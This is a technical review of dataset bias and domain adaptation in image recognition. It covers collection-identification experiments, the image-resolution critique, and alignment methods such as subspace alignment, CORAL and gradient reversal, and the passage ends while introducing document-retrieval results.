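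SIFT gained less. Its average accuracy on foreign collections rose from 13.5% to 15.0% in Tommasi and Tuytelaars's earlier test on Caltech256, ImageNet and SUN. On a smaller benchmark, self-labelling helped in eight of nine pairs of collections but cut accuracy from 54.1% to 41.4% in the ninth. The method also takes the same number of images for every category. That suits a test set with 30 images per category, as Caltech256 had here, but if a category is rare or absent in the target, the method will fill that category's quota with images of other things.

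## Telling modern image collections apart

The collections in these tests were small, and several had an obvious style, such as toys against a blue background. Researchers have since gathered collections of millions or billions of web images, partly hoping to cover the visual world more evenly. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested whether a classifier could still identify the collection an image came from.

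Liu and He's main test used three collections: YFCC, with 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from across the web; and DataComp, with a billion images from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They drew a million training images and 10,000 test images from each, and trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with 27 million weights, to identify which collection an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of the test images, where guessing would average 33.3%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

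The choice of network made little difference. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 77.8%, a small vision transformer 82.4%, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, 83.8%. Even a version of ConvNeXt with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

The choice of collections mattered more. Liu and He added ImageNet, WIT (images from Wikipedia) and LAION, and tried all 20 ways of picking three collections out of the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and only the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION scored below 80%. Both collections come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered them with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits its caption. Collections made in similar ways are evidently harder to tell apart.

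### Memorising and generalising

A large network can memorise arbitrary labels, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew three "pseudo-datasets" from YFCC alone, which should not differ systematically. With 10,000 images in each and no augmentation, the network learned to label every training image correctly. With 100,000 in each, training failed because the network could no longer memorise the labels. Its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, even when its training accuracy was perfect.

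With the real collections, training on more images raised accuracy on new images from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million. The network had therefore learned patterns that also occur in images outside its training set.

A network can learn these regularities without being trained to tell collections apart. Liu and He froze the features of a masked autoencoder, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, and trained a linear probe on them to identify which collection each image came from. The probe was right for 76.2% of images when the autoencoder had been trained on ImageNet, and for 78.4% when it had been trained on the three collections. The same architecture trained directly on the identification task reached 82.9%.

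They also ran the experiment in reverse, using features from a network trained only to identify which of the three collections an image came from. A linear probe on these features classified 27.7% of ImageNet's images correctly, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 68.0% for the masked autoencoder. Some of what distinguishes the collections therefore also helps distinguish objects, but this result doesn't show what the signature consists of.

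### Removing one kind of information at a time

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested what information distinguishes the three collections by transforming their images before training. Each transformation keeps some kinds of information and discards others, and a new network learns to name the collection from what is left. Their reference accuracy on untransformed images was 82.0%, slightly below Liu and He's because they trained for less time.

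| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0 |
| HOG drawings | 79.9 |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2 |
| Images rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance from the camera | 73.1 |
| Edges | 71.0 |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4 |
| Map of object and surface types | 69.8 |
| Long captions written by a network | 66.1 |
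| SIFT keypoint drawings | 65.2 |
| Short captions written by a network | 63.8 |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9 |
| New images generated from the short captions | 58.1 |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Mean colour of the image | 48.5 |

Every version of the images can be classified by collection with better-than-chance accuracy, even when each image is reduced to its mean colour. Mean colour works mainly because YFCC images are darker than those in the other two collections, which are hard to tell apart by colour.

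These figures can't be added together, because several of them can reflect the same property of an image. A white background, for instance, affects the mean colour, the edges and the caption. When Zeng and colleagues gave the network both object boxes and outlines, it reached 73.1%, no more than with outlines alone.

The captions and object names indicate that the collections differ in subject matter. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds. But the network can tell the collections apart without whole objects. Its accuracy was still about 80% after Zeng and colleagues cut the images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them. A patch of that size shows texture, sharpness and perhaps part of an object, but not the layout of a scene.

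The signature also appears in generated images. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each collection, and a network matched the generated images to the right collection 77.6% of the time.

### What the HOG and SIFT results mean

HOG discards colour and normalises contrast, yet accuracy at identifying an image's collection was only 2.1 points lower on HOG drawings than on the original images. This hand-crafted descriptor therefore doesn't remove the signature that distinguishes the collections. Torralba and Efros had already found this on a smaller scale with a linear classifier on HOG visual words.

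The HOG and SIFT results are less directly comparable with those for learned descriptors than they appear. Zeng and colleagues drew the features as pictures and trained a ConvNeXt on a million of these pictures from each collection, instead of feeding the feature vectors to a simple classifier. The 79.9% therefore measures how well a strong network can tell the collections apart using HOG features. A linear probe on HOG might do far worse.

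The SIFT drawings show each keypoint as a circle, with its position, size and orientation. They leave out the SIFT descriptor, the 128 numbers that describe the patch around each keypoint, so the 65.2% comes from where SIFT finds keypoints and at what scale.

The HOG drawings may also give the network a cue unrelated to shape, namely the original size of each image. Zeng and colleagues made the drawings before resizing the images to a common size. If HOG's cells have a fixed size in pixels, a small image yields a few cells that look large after resizing, while a large image yields many that look small. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem for the shuffled patches by resizing the images first.

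### The resolution objection

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) centre their critique, *What Are We Really Measuring?*, on image size. They were struck that a network with 7,000 weights had easily beaten human experts at a task that supposedly depends on image content. They compared the images' original sizes, taking the average of height and width, and found clear differences between the collections. DataComp dominates among images of about 100 pixels, while CC is more common at about 640.

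Liu and He resized and cropped all images to 224 by 224 pixels, and noted that the network therefore could not use image size directly. But resizing still leaves traces of the original size, because enlarging a 100-pixel image to 224 pixels makes it blurry, while shrinking a 640-pixel image keeps it sharp. A network can thus learn that blurry images tend to come from DataComp, without recognising anything in them.

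Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell the same three collections apart, with accuracies between 84.2% and 86.5%, then showed them artificial textures without any objects. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 made at 640 by 640, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. This is good evidence that the networks respond to original size, although the effect at 640 pixels is much weaker. Because textures contain few other cues, the test doesn't show how much the networks depend on size when a picture also contains recognizable objects or scenes.

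They also shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, which makes most images about equally blurry. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points, to between 68.4% and 71.6%. Part of that drop must come from lost detail in the objects themselves, so the full drop overstates the role of resizing. But Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that the procedure doesn't remove every trace of the original size.

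Saleknia and Sabokrou got their highest accuracies from "residual images". They shrank each image to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and subtracted the original. Networks trained on these differences assigned 88% to 89% of images to the right collection, more than networks trained on the images themselves. They attribute this to resizing alone, but subtracting a blurred copy from an image is also a standard way to bring out edges, and SIFT's first step does something similar. Residual images of large photographs therefore contain outlines and lettering as well as traces of size, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

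### Does the autoencoder result answer the objection?

Zeng and colleagues anticipated that differences in compression or resolution might reveal which collection an image came from. Their autoencoder reduces an image from 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers to 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288, then rebuilds it. With the rebuilt images, accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 77.4%, and they concluded that such low-level traces probably matter less than content.

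This is reasonable for compression artefacts, because much of the finest pixel pattern should disappear, but it doesn't answer the objection about resolution. The autoencoder receives images already resized to 256 pixels wide, so a small picture is blurry before it goes in, and a good autoencoder preserves the blur.

The "coarse structure" result in the table is more informative. Its filter keeps at most 40 alternations of light and dark across the network's input, while a picture 100 pixels wide can hold up to 50, since each needs two pixels. The filter therefore removes most of the difference in sharpness between small and large pictures, yet accuracy was still 70.4%, without colour. Liu and He had also got 78.4% after reducing all images to 64 by 64 pixels, which should remove much of the blur that comes from enlarging small pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that Liu and He's corruptions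 leave the traces of resolution intact, but they don't discuss this test.

The captions are the best evidence that content matters. A caption such as "a dog drinks from a stream" doesn't describe the image's sharpness, yet a language model identified the right collection from such captions for 63.8% of images, or 66.1% with longer ones. A little information about image quality could still affect the captions, because the captioning network might mention that a picture is blurry or describe tiny pictures less accurately. But this seems unlikely to explain accuracy 30 percentage points above chance.

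Saleknia and Sabokrou also suggest that more training images help because a larger sample gives a better estimate of each collection's range of sizes. In their own plots, however, a sample of 2,000 CC images already matches the collection's size distribution almost perfectly, while Liu and He's accuracy kept rising between 10,000 and a million images. This counts against the explanation, though a network might still need more images to learn to infer size from blur.

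The tests with little or no fine detail give accuracies between about 64% and 78%. The images' original size probably contributes to the remaining accuracy, but no experiment has yet isolated its share.

### Clustering without collection labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose another way to measure how much collections differ in content. They compute features with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images, reduce them to 20 numbers per image, and use k-means to sort the images into three groups. They then match groups to collections in the way that gives the highest accuracy, which was 46.95%, compared with 66.91% for a linear probe on the same frozen features. They conclude that supervised tests greatly overstate the differences in content.

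To check whether clustering ignores resolution, the researchers mixed DataComp images with copies that a network had enlarged and sharpened. The content was the same, so a measure of content should not separate them. Clustering was right 50.01% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a linear probe reached 76.61%. This result supports their suspicion of linear probes, because it shows that DINOv2's features carry traces of resolution.

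However, clustering can miss real differences in content. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the animals sit in one collection and stand in the other. If species affects the features more than posture does, k-means with two groups will separate dogs from cats, and each group will contain half of each collection. The groups will then predict the collection with 50% accuracy, although posture identifies it perfectly. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of groups from two to ten, and the groups always matched the collections weakly, but ten groups are few for images that cover most of what people photograph.

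The 46.95% is therefore better read as a lower bound on how well content separates the collections. The captions raise that bound to between 64% and 66%.

### Carrying a signature and relying on it

None of these experiments tests whether the signature harms object recognition. Tommasi and colleagues' earlier results suggested that it does not have to. DeCAF features revealed which collection an image came from more clearly than SIFT features did, yet a classifier trained on toy cars recognised real cars far better with DeCAF than with SIFT.

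A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose each image has a feature vector of two numbers. The first is 1 for cows and 0 for horses. The second is the source signature, which is 0 for images from Flickr and 1.2 for images from elsewhere. A probe can identify the source perfectly from the second number, while a cow classifier that uses only the first works equally well on both sources.

Training can change this, as with the cows photographed at noon and the horses at dusk. If most of the training images of cows come from Flickr and most of those of horses come from elsewhere, a classifier may give weight to the second number.

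A classifier that compares whole vectors can make mistakes even without such training. A cow from elsewhere has the vector (1, 1.2). It is 1.2 away from a Flickr cow at (1, 0), but only 1 away from a horse from elsewhere at (0, 1.2). A program that copies the label of the nearest image would label the cow a horse.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, observed this effect in the frozen features of 47 networks. They tested for traces that people can barely see, such as the strength of JPEG compression. For the most sensitive networks, a linear probe could correctly identify more than 80% of the time which of six compression settings an image had. Some features also carry traces of the camera. The researchers then classified objects by their nearest neighbours, varying only how the compression settings related to the labels.

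When Ramos and colleagues assigned the settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting, but for some networks it changed markedly when the settings followed the labels. The trace of the settings helped when images of the correct class shared the test image's setting and all others had a different one, and it hurt when the wrong classes shared that setting instead. Ramos and colleagues call these arrangements extreme, since they rebuilt the comparison set for every test image. The features were the same throughout, so a probe for compression would have given the same result whether the trace was harmless or harmful.

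*Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), examined what makes a network sensitive to such traces. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 for each of several values of p.

At p = 0, a linear probe predicted the compression setting barely better than chance. As p rose, the features encoded more of the compression trace, and mismatched settings impaired object recognition more. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed about the same for weak correlations and fell for strong ones. But accuracy rose with p on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, so on a test set from the same source, the networks that did worst on ordinary images would have scored highest.

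The two quantities don't always change together. When Stojnić and colleagues varied the link between captions and camera settings, a stronger link consistently made mismatched cameras more disruptive but had no clear effect on how well a probe could read the settings.

How accurately a probe predicts compression also depends on the layer it uses. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy rose up to the third of five blocks and then declined. In a network trained on data where compression was strongly linked to class, it kept rising through the last block. A network can therefore pick up a signature in early layers and discard part of it in later ones if the signature did little to help predict the labels during training.

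Reliance is difficult to test directly for YFCC, CC and DataComp because the collections share no object labels. Liu and He instead trained networks without labels to match different crops and recolourings of the same image. On each of the six collections, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error. Training on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, gave the lowest average error. By this measure, learned features fit their own collection best, but the test does not show how many objects they would misclassify in other collections.

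## Adapting from shop photographs to webcam images

Office is much smaller than these web collections, but its three sources share object labels. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, collecting pictures of 31 kinds of object, such as staplers, mugs and laptops, from each source. Researchers have used Office mainly to study domain adaptation, which means using target images to change the features or the classifier.

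### The Office images

The Amazon images are product photographs from the online shop, about 90 per class, taken in studio light and usually from one standard viewpoint. For the other two sources, Saenko and colleagues photographed five objects per class in an office with a digital SLR camera (DSLR) and a webcam. The DSLR pictures are sharp, at 4288 by 2848 pixels, while the webcam pictures are noisy, with distorted colours and only 640 by 480 pixels.

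Moving from DSLR to webcam mostly changes the camera, because both sources show the same five staplers. Moving from Amazon to webcam also changes the light, the background, the viewpoint and the staplers. The DSLR-to-webcam transfer is better controlled, but it is also easier, because a classifier can succeed by recognising a particular stapler without having learned what staplers have in common.

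Saenko and colleagues converted the pictures to grey and computed SURF, a hand-crafted local descriptor similar to SIFT but with 64 numbers per patch. They counted how often each of 800 visual words appeared in each picture. They had made these words by clustering descriptors from Amazon images, so part of the pipeline was fitted to one of the three sources.

An SVM trained on these counts from web pictures classified 54% of new web pictures correctly but only 20% of pictures from real surroundings. A more elaborate nearest-neighbour method classified 61% of the web pictures correctly but only 19% of the others. With a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, accuracy fell from 31% to 25% between DSLR and webcam. Between Amazon and webcam it fell from 33% to 3%, about the same as guessing among 31 classes.

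To adapt this classifier, Saenko and colleagues labelled three target images per class and learned a new distance between feature vectors. Their program compares pairs with one image from each source and adjusts the distance until pairs of the same class are close together and pairs of different classes are far apart. Accuracy from Amazon to webcam rose from 3% to 44%, or 48% with a variant that transforms only one of the two sources. But a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only the labelled webcam images reached 43%, so the Amazon images had added little. (For the same webcam-only baseline, the DSLR-to-webcam row of the results gives 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

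A second experiment is better evidence that adaptation can work. Saenko and colleagues learned the distance from half of the classes, using pairs of pictures of the same object in a similar pose. They then tested it on the other half, for which they used no target labels. Webcam-to-DSLR accuracy rose from 37% to 49%, or to 53% with the variant. Part of the difference between the two cameras is therefore common to many classes, so a correction learned on some objects can help with others.

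### Replacing SURF with DeCAF

Three years later, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) ran the same transfers in *DeCAF* with features from a network trained on ImageNet. They compared SVMs trained on source images, on a few labelled target images per class, and on both. The last row of the table gives the best of three adaptation methods, which also used target labels.

| Training data | Amazon to webcam: SURF | Amazon to webcam: DeCAF6 | DSLR to webcam: SURF | DSLR to webcam: DeCAF6 |
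|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 11.1 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 91.5 |
| Labelled target images only | 51.1 | 78.3 | 51.1 | 78.3 |
| Both together | 23.2 | 80.7 | 46.3 | 94.8 |
| Both, with the best adaptation | 40.3 | 82.1 | 55.1 | 93.3 |

From Amazon to webcam, replacing SURF with DeCAF raised source-only accuracy by 41 points. Adapting the SURF classifier, which required target labels, raised it by 29 points. DeCAF without adaptation therefore beat adapted SURF by 12 points on this transfer, and the gap was 36 points from DSLR to webcam.

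With SURF, adding Amazon images to the webcam training images cut the SVM's accuracy from 51.1% to 23.2%. The usual protocol takes 20 Amazon images per class and only three from the webcam, so the SVM mostly fitted the wrong source. With DeCAF, adding the Amazon images raised accuracy slightly, from 78.3% to 80.7%, and the best adaptation method added another 1.5 points. The SURF results depend heavily on the choice of classifier. Logistic regression, which is also linear, reached only 24.3% when trained on the same labelled webcam images, and adaptation with SURF looks useful compared with that baseline.

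Donahue and colleagues conclude that with DeCAF the shift between DSLR and webcam images is "largely non-existent". A classifier trained on DSLR images scored 91.5%, against 78.3% for one trained on the few labelled webcam images. But both cameras photographed the same objects, so this result shows that DeCAF tolerates a worse camera and is little evidence of how it handles new objects. *Domain Adaptation for Visual Applications* (2017), a survey, adds that Office images are still fairly similar to those used to train such networks. Part of DeCAF's advantage may therefore be due to a smaller shift.

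### Subspace alignment

The remaining methods in this comparison use target images without labels. Subspace alignment (Fernando, Habrard and colleagues, 2014, *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*) is among the simplest.

1. In each domain, the program scales every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It runs PCA separately on source and target and keeps the d directions along which the images vary most. These form the columns of two matrices, X_S and X_T.
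3. It computes M = X_SᵀX_T. Each entry of M is the cosine of the angle between a source direction and a target direction.
4. It describes each target image by its d coordinates along the target directions, and each source image by its d coordinates along the source directions, multiplied by M.
5. It trains a classifier on the transformed source images and applies it to the target images.

Suppose there are two features and d is 1. If the source images vary mostly along (1, 0) and the target images along (0.8, 0.6), M is 0.8. A source image at (5, 2) has the coordinate 5, which becomes 4 when multiplied by M. A target image at (4, 3) has the coordinate 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. The classifier therefore compares 4 with 5.

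Fernando and colleagues tested the method on ten of the Office classes, with Caltech images as a fourth domain, which gives 12 source-to-target transfers. On the original SURF features, a linear classifier could tell source from target images 98.1% of the time. After subspace alignment, this fell to 53.2%, close to guessing. Average recognition accuracy with an SVM improved much less, from 38.6% to 45.9%. Self-labelling, which adds confidently classified target images to the training set, averaged 45.0% in the same comparison.

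After alignment, a linear classifier could barely tell the two domains apart, yet more than half of the objects were still misclassified. Some of those errors occur because SURF describes these objects poorly in any domain. Others can remain because alignment matches the two sets of images as a whole, which doesn't guarantee that mugs from one domain end up near mugs from the other.

Fernando and colleagues also replaced the visual words with Fisher vectors and used all 31 classes. Alignment then raised accuracy on webcam images from 62.7% to 71.6% when the classifier was trained on DSLR images, but left it at 17% when the classifier was trained on Amazon images.

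### CORAL

Subspace alignment matches directions but ignores how widely the images spread along them. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed correlation alignment (CORAL), which corrects both. It uses the covariance matrix of each domain, a table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. If C_S and C_T are the matrices for source and target, CORAL looks for a matrix A that minimises

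‖AᵀC_S A − C_T‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries. When both covariance matrices can be inverted, a solution is A = C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2). The first factor removes the source's correlations, and the second puts in the target's.

For example, suppose each image is described by two features, brightness and sharpness, each scaled to variance 1 in both sets. Bright images tend to be sharp in the shop photographs (covariance 0.6) but blurry in the webcam images (covariance −0.6). Scaling each feature separately can't remove this difference, because the variances are already equal.

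The variance along (1, 1), the direction in which brightness and sharpness rise together, is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 in the source and 0.4 in the target. Along (1, −1), it is 0.4 in the source and 1.6 in the target. CORAL therefore shrinks the source by √(0.4 / 1.6) = 0.5 along the first direction and stretches it by √(1.6 / 0.4) = 2 along the second. The matrix A for this transformation has rows (1.25, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.25). A source image at (2, 1) moves to (2 × 1.25 − 0.75, −2 × 0.75 + 1.25) = (1.75, −0.25) and keeps its label. The classifier then trains on the moved source images.

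In practice, Sun and colleagues add 1 to every diagonal entry of both matrices before computing A, because real covariance matrices often can't be inverted. In the example, this would stop the correction about halfway, at a correlation of 0.07 instead of −0.6. Adding 1 matters less for directions with a large variance, and network features have some of these. The largest value Sun and colleagues report for the covariance of Amazon images is 354 with DeCAF-like features and 27 with SURF.

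A network can also learn to match covariances during training, a method called Deep CORAL. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the extra loss as ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²), where d is the number of features. In the example, two entries of the covariance matrices differ by 1.2, so the loss is (1.44 + 1.44) / 16 = 0.18. Both versions of CORAL ignore any difference between domains that leaves the covariances unchanged, a limit that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. Two domains can have equal covariances and still place the classes differently.

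### Gradient reversal

Adversarial alignment trains a second classifier to distinguish the domains, and changes the features to make that classifier less accurate. It doesn't require specifying in advance which statistics should match. Ganin and Lempitsky's version trains the feature extractor, the label classifier and the domain classifier together.

1. A feature network turns source and target images into vectors.
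2. A label classifier predicts the object from the vector. Only source images train it, because only they have labels.
3. A domain classifier predicts whether the vector came from the source or the target.
4. Training computes, for every weight, how a small change would affect each classifier's error. These quantities are the gradients.
5. Both classifiers change their own weights to reduce their own errors. On the way back to the feature network, however, a special layer multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −α, so the features change in the direction that makes the domains harder to tell apart.

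Suppose the gradient for one weight in the feature network is −0.3 for the label error and −0.5 for the domain error, so raising the weight would reduce both errors. With α = 1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training lowers the weight, which improves alignment but loses some label accuracy. With α = 0.1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.05 = −0.25, so training raises the weight.

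All three methods try to reduce the divergence term of the Ben-David bound, but not λ, the error of the best joint classifier.

### What adaptation added to network features

Sun and colleagues compared these methods on all 31 classes with AlexNet features. For the fourth and fifth rows, they first fine-tuned the network on source images. The last column averages all six transfers between the three domains.

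| Features and adaptation | Amazon to webcam | DSLR to webcam | Webcam to DSLR | Six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, none | 50.6 | 93.1 | 97.4 | 64.4 |
| Frozen, subspace alignment | 42.5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 54.0 |
| Frozen, CORAL | 53.1 | 94.6 | 98.2 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned, none | 53.0 | 94.8 | 99.1 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned, CORAL | 61.9 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 69.4 |
| Gradient reversal | 67.3 | 94.0 | 93.7 | – |

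From Amazon to webcam, gradient reversal scored 14 points higher than the fine-tuned network without adaptation, and CORAL scored 9 points higher. Both gains are substantial but much smaller than the 41 points gained by replacing SURF with DeCAF. Averaged over the six transfers, CORAL added 2.5 points to frozen features and 3.9 to fine-tuned ones. On the ten-class version with SURF, CORAL raised the average by 8.9 points, from 37.8% to 46.7%, though that average covers different classes and transfers. The gradient reversal scores are only roughly comparable with the others, because Sun and colleagues took some competing results from the papers that proposed those methods.

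Sun and colleagues found that subspace alignment lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, while Fernando and colleagues had found that it barely changed accuracy with DeCAF6 features and an SVM (from 91.3% to 91.8% for DSLR to webcam, and from 47.9% to 47.2% for Amazon to webcam). The number of directions kept could explain the difference, since PCA with too few directions discards information that the classifier needs. In a third test, *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) also found that subspace methods don't model the remaining shift in DeCAF features well. Subspace alignment made SURF domains nearly indistinguishable, but it gave little or no benefit with DeCAF, the better descriptor.

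CORAL's gains were also small on the harder collections of Tommasi and Tuytelaars's testbed. With DeCAF7 and all source images, average accuracy rose from 38.5% to 40.2%, while accuracy for transfer from Caltech256 to ImageNet rose only from 66.1% to 66.2%. These results are consistent with reports cited by Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* that training a network on a large dataset reduces dataset bias but does not remove it.

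Accuracy on two of Office's six transfers was already near 100% in 2015. From webcam to DSLR, the fine-tuned network reached 99.1% without adaptation, and CORAL's 99.5% corresponds to about two errors in the 423 DSLR images that Saenko and colleagues reported. Adaptation has little room to improve these results, but it can make them worse, as gradient reversal's 93.7% suggests. Transfers to Amazon leave much more room for improvement. From webcam to Amazon, no method in the comparison exceeded 48.2%, probably because five staplers from one office are too few to learn what staplers in a shop look like, and aligning the features can't supply the missing examples.

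### When alignment does harm

Suppose a descriptor consists of one number that is 1 for every mug and 0 for every stapler, in both domains. A classifier that uses this number makes no mistakes in either domain. Suppose also that the source has 50 mugs and 50 staplers, while the target has 90 mugs and 10 staplers. The number is then 1 for half of the source images and 90% of the target images, so a domain classifier can do better than chance, which alignment methods are designed to prevent.

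If the descriptor stays correct on the source, perfect alignment requires half of the target images to have the value 1, as in the source. At least 40 of the 90 target mugs must then get the value for a stapler, so alignment raises the target error from 0% to at least 40%.

The argument holds for any two-class classifier. After perfect alignment, the classifier predicts "mug" equally often in both domains. Its error in each domain is at least the difference between that rate and the true share of mugs. The two errors therefore add up to at least the difference between the true shares, here 90% − 50% = 40%.

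Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general result that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (label distance − feature distance)².

Both distances are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The result applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. In the example the label distance is 0.383 and the feature distance is 0, so the errors must total at least ½ × 0.383² = 7.3%. This is much weaker than the 40% from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues say their bound isn't always tight. But it shows that when class proportions differ, a method that aligns the features closely and has a low source error must have a higher target error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional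 Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" in this situation.

Alignment can also fail when the class proportions are equal. In another example by Zhao and colleagues, source images are numbers between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target images are numbers between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ is always right. Adding 1 to the source numbers and subtracting 1 from the target numbers aligns the domains perfectly between 0 and 1, but class 1 is now the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that labels a number correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. In the Ben-David bound, alignment has removed the divergence but raised λ from 0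 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with gradient reversal on three collections of handwritten, postal and house-number digits. Target accuracy rose steeply within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences in how often each digit occurs. The curves fit this explanation, and they saw similar ones on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. But matching a digit in the source with a different digit in the target could also cause a decline, and it is impossible to tell the two causes apart from the curves alone.

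Fernando and colleagues warn that subspace alignment may fail when class proportions differ significantly between the source and target images. Unlabelled target images alone usually can't reveal such a difference. Tests on Office rarely expose this problem because the usual protocol draws the same number of source images for every class, and the office pictures show five objects of each kind.

Alignment can also be unnecessarily strict. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples where the source and target partly overlap and training on the source alone does better than learning features that look the same in both domains.

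### Paintings, cartoons and sketches

Office contains only photographs. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, a dataset with larger differences in style. It has 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022). Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth, a task called domain generalisation. It is harder than adaptation in one respect, because the program sees no target images before the test.

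Scores differ considerably between styles. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) reports a method that redraws training images in the style of paintings and scored 96.3% on photographs, 84.6% on paintings, 78.8% on cartoons and 78.9% on sketches. The gain over earlier methods was largest on sketches, which have outlines but little of the surface texture found in the other styles.

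Many specialised methods for this task, including versions of CORAL and gradient reversal, add a term to the training loss that makes the source domains look alike. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods under equal conditions in DomainBed, a test suite that includes PACS. Their baseline, plain training that pools the source domains and minimises the average error, beat all previously published results, and none of the specialised methods beat it by a significant margin.

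*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reprints scores from the official DomainBed repository. On PACS, plain training reached 85.5% and CORAL 86.2%, while five other methods scored between 83.5% and 84.9%. Averaged over six datasets, CORAL had the highest score of the seven, 71.8%, compared with 70.9% for plain training. This difference is small compared with those between descriptors in Office. The scores also don't show whether CORAL helps in adaptation, because here it could only align the source domains with each other.

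Results also depend on how settings are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that choosing them with held-out images from the training domains worked better than holding out one whole domain at a time. Without target labels, nobody can tell which settings would work best on the target.

*ERM++* (2023) reports that more careful tuning improved plain training further, enough to outperform all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. On these datasets, the tuned version also performed about as well as UniDG, a method that updates the network on the test images themselves.

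## Moving from one collection of document pages to others

In Office and PACS, the images change but the categories stay the same. Software that sorts scanned mail often has to handle new categories as well, since every customer has its own forms and invoices. In 2016, Csurka and colleagues compared document descriptors under both kinds of change. They fitted several descriptors to one large collection of document pages and then reused them, unchanged, on six others.

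### Features fitted to tobacco documents

The source collection, RVL-CDIP, has 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume. The pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies.

Two of the descriptors are hand-crafted. The first, a run-length histogram, converts a page to black and white and counts runs of same-coloured pixels in four directions. It sorts the runs into 11 bins by length (1, 2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on), separately for each colour and each of 121 page regions, which gives 4 × 2 × 11 × 121 = 10,648 numbers. None of it is fitted to data. The second is a Fisher vector built on SIFT. Its PCA directions and Gaussian mixture are fitted to RVL-CDIP pages without using their labels.

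The learned descriptors come from AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network. Csurka and colleagues started with ImageNet weights for both and fine-tuned them to recognise the 16 categories. They also built a hybrid by training a network's fully connected layers on top of Fisher vectors.

On new RVL-CDIP pages, GoogLeNet classified 90.7% correctly and AlexNet 90.1%. A linear SVM reached 85.1% with Fisher vectors and 75.6% with run lengths. The hybrid, which uses a stronger classifier on the same Fisher vectors, reached 89.3%, closing 4.2 of the 5.6 points between the linear SVM and GoogLeNet.

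### Six other collections

NIST contains 12 kinds of American tax form. MARG has the first pages of medical articles, sorted by layout, and CLEF-IP has patent figures such as flowcharts and chemical structures. IH1, IH2 and IH3 are private collections of customers' documents. IH1 has 14 broad types, IH2 has 72 narrow ones that often depend on layout, and IH3 has 63 that also depend on which customer sent the document.

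For retrieval, Csurka and colleagues used one half of each collection as queries and ranked the other half by similarity to each query. The scores below are AP averaged over the queries. Retrieval doesn't reuse a classifier trained on RVL-CDIP, so the scores compare descriptors on the same target but don't measure how much performance drops from source to target.

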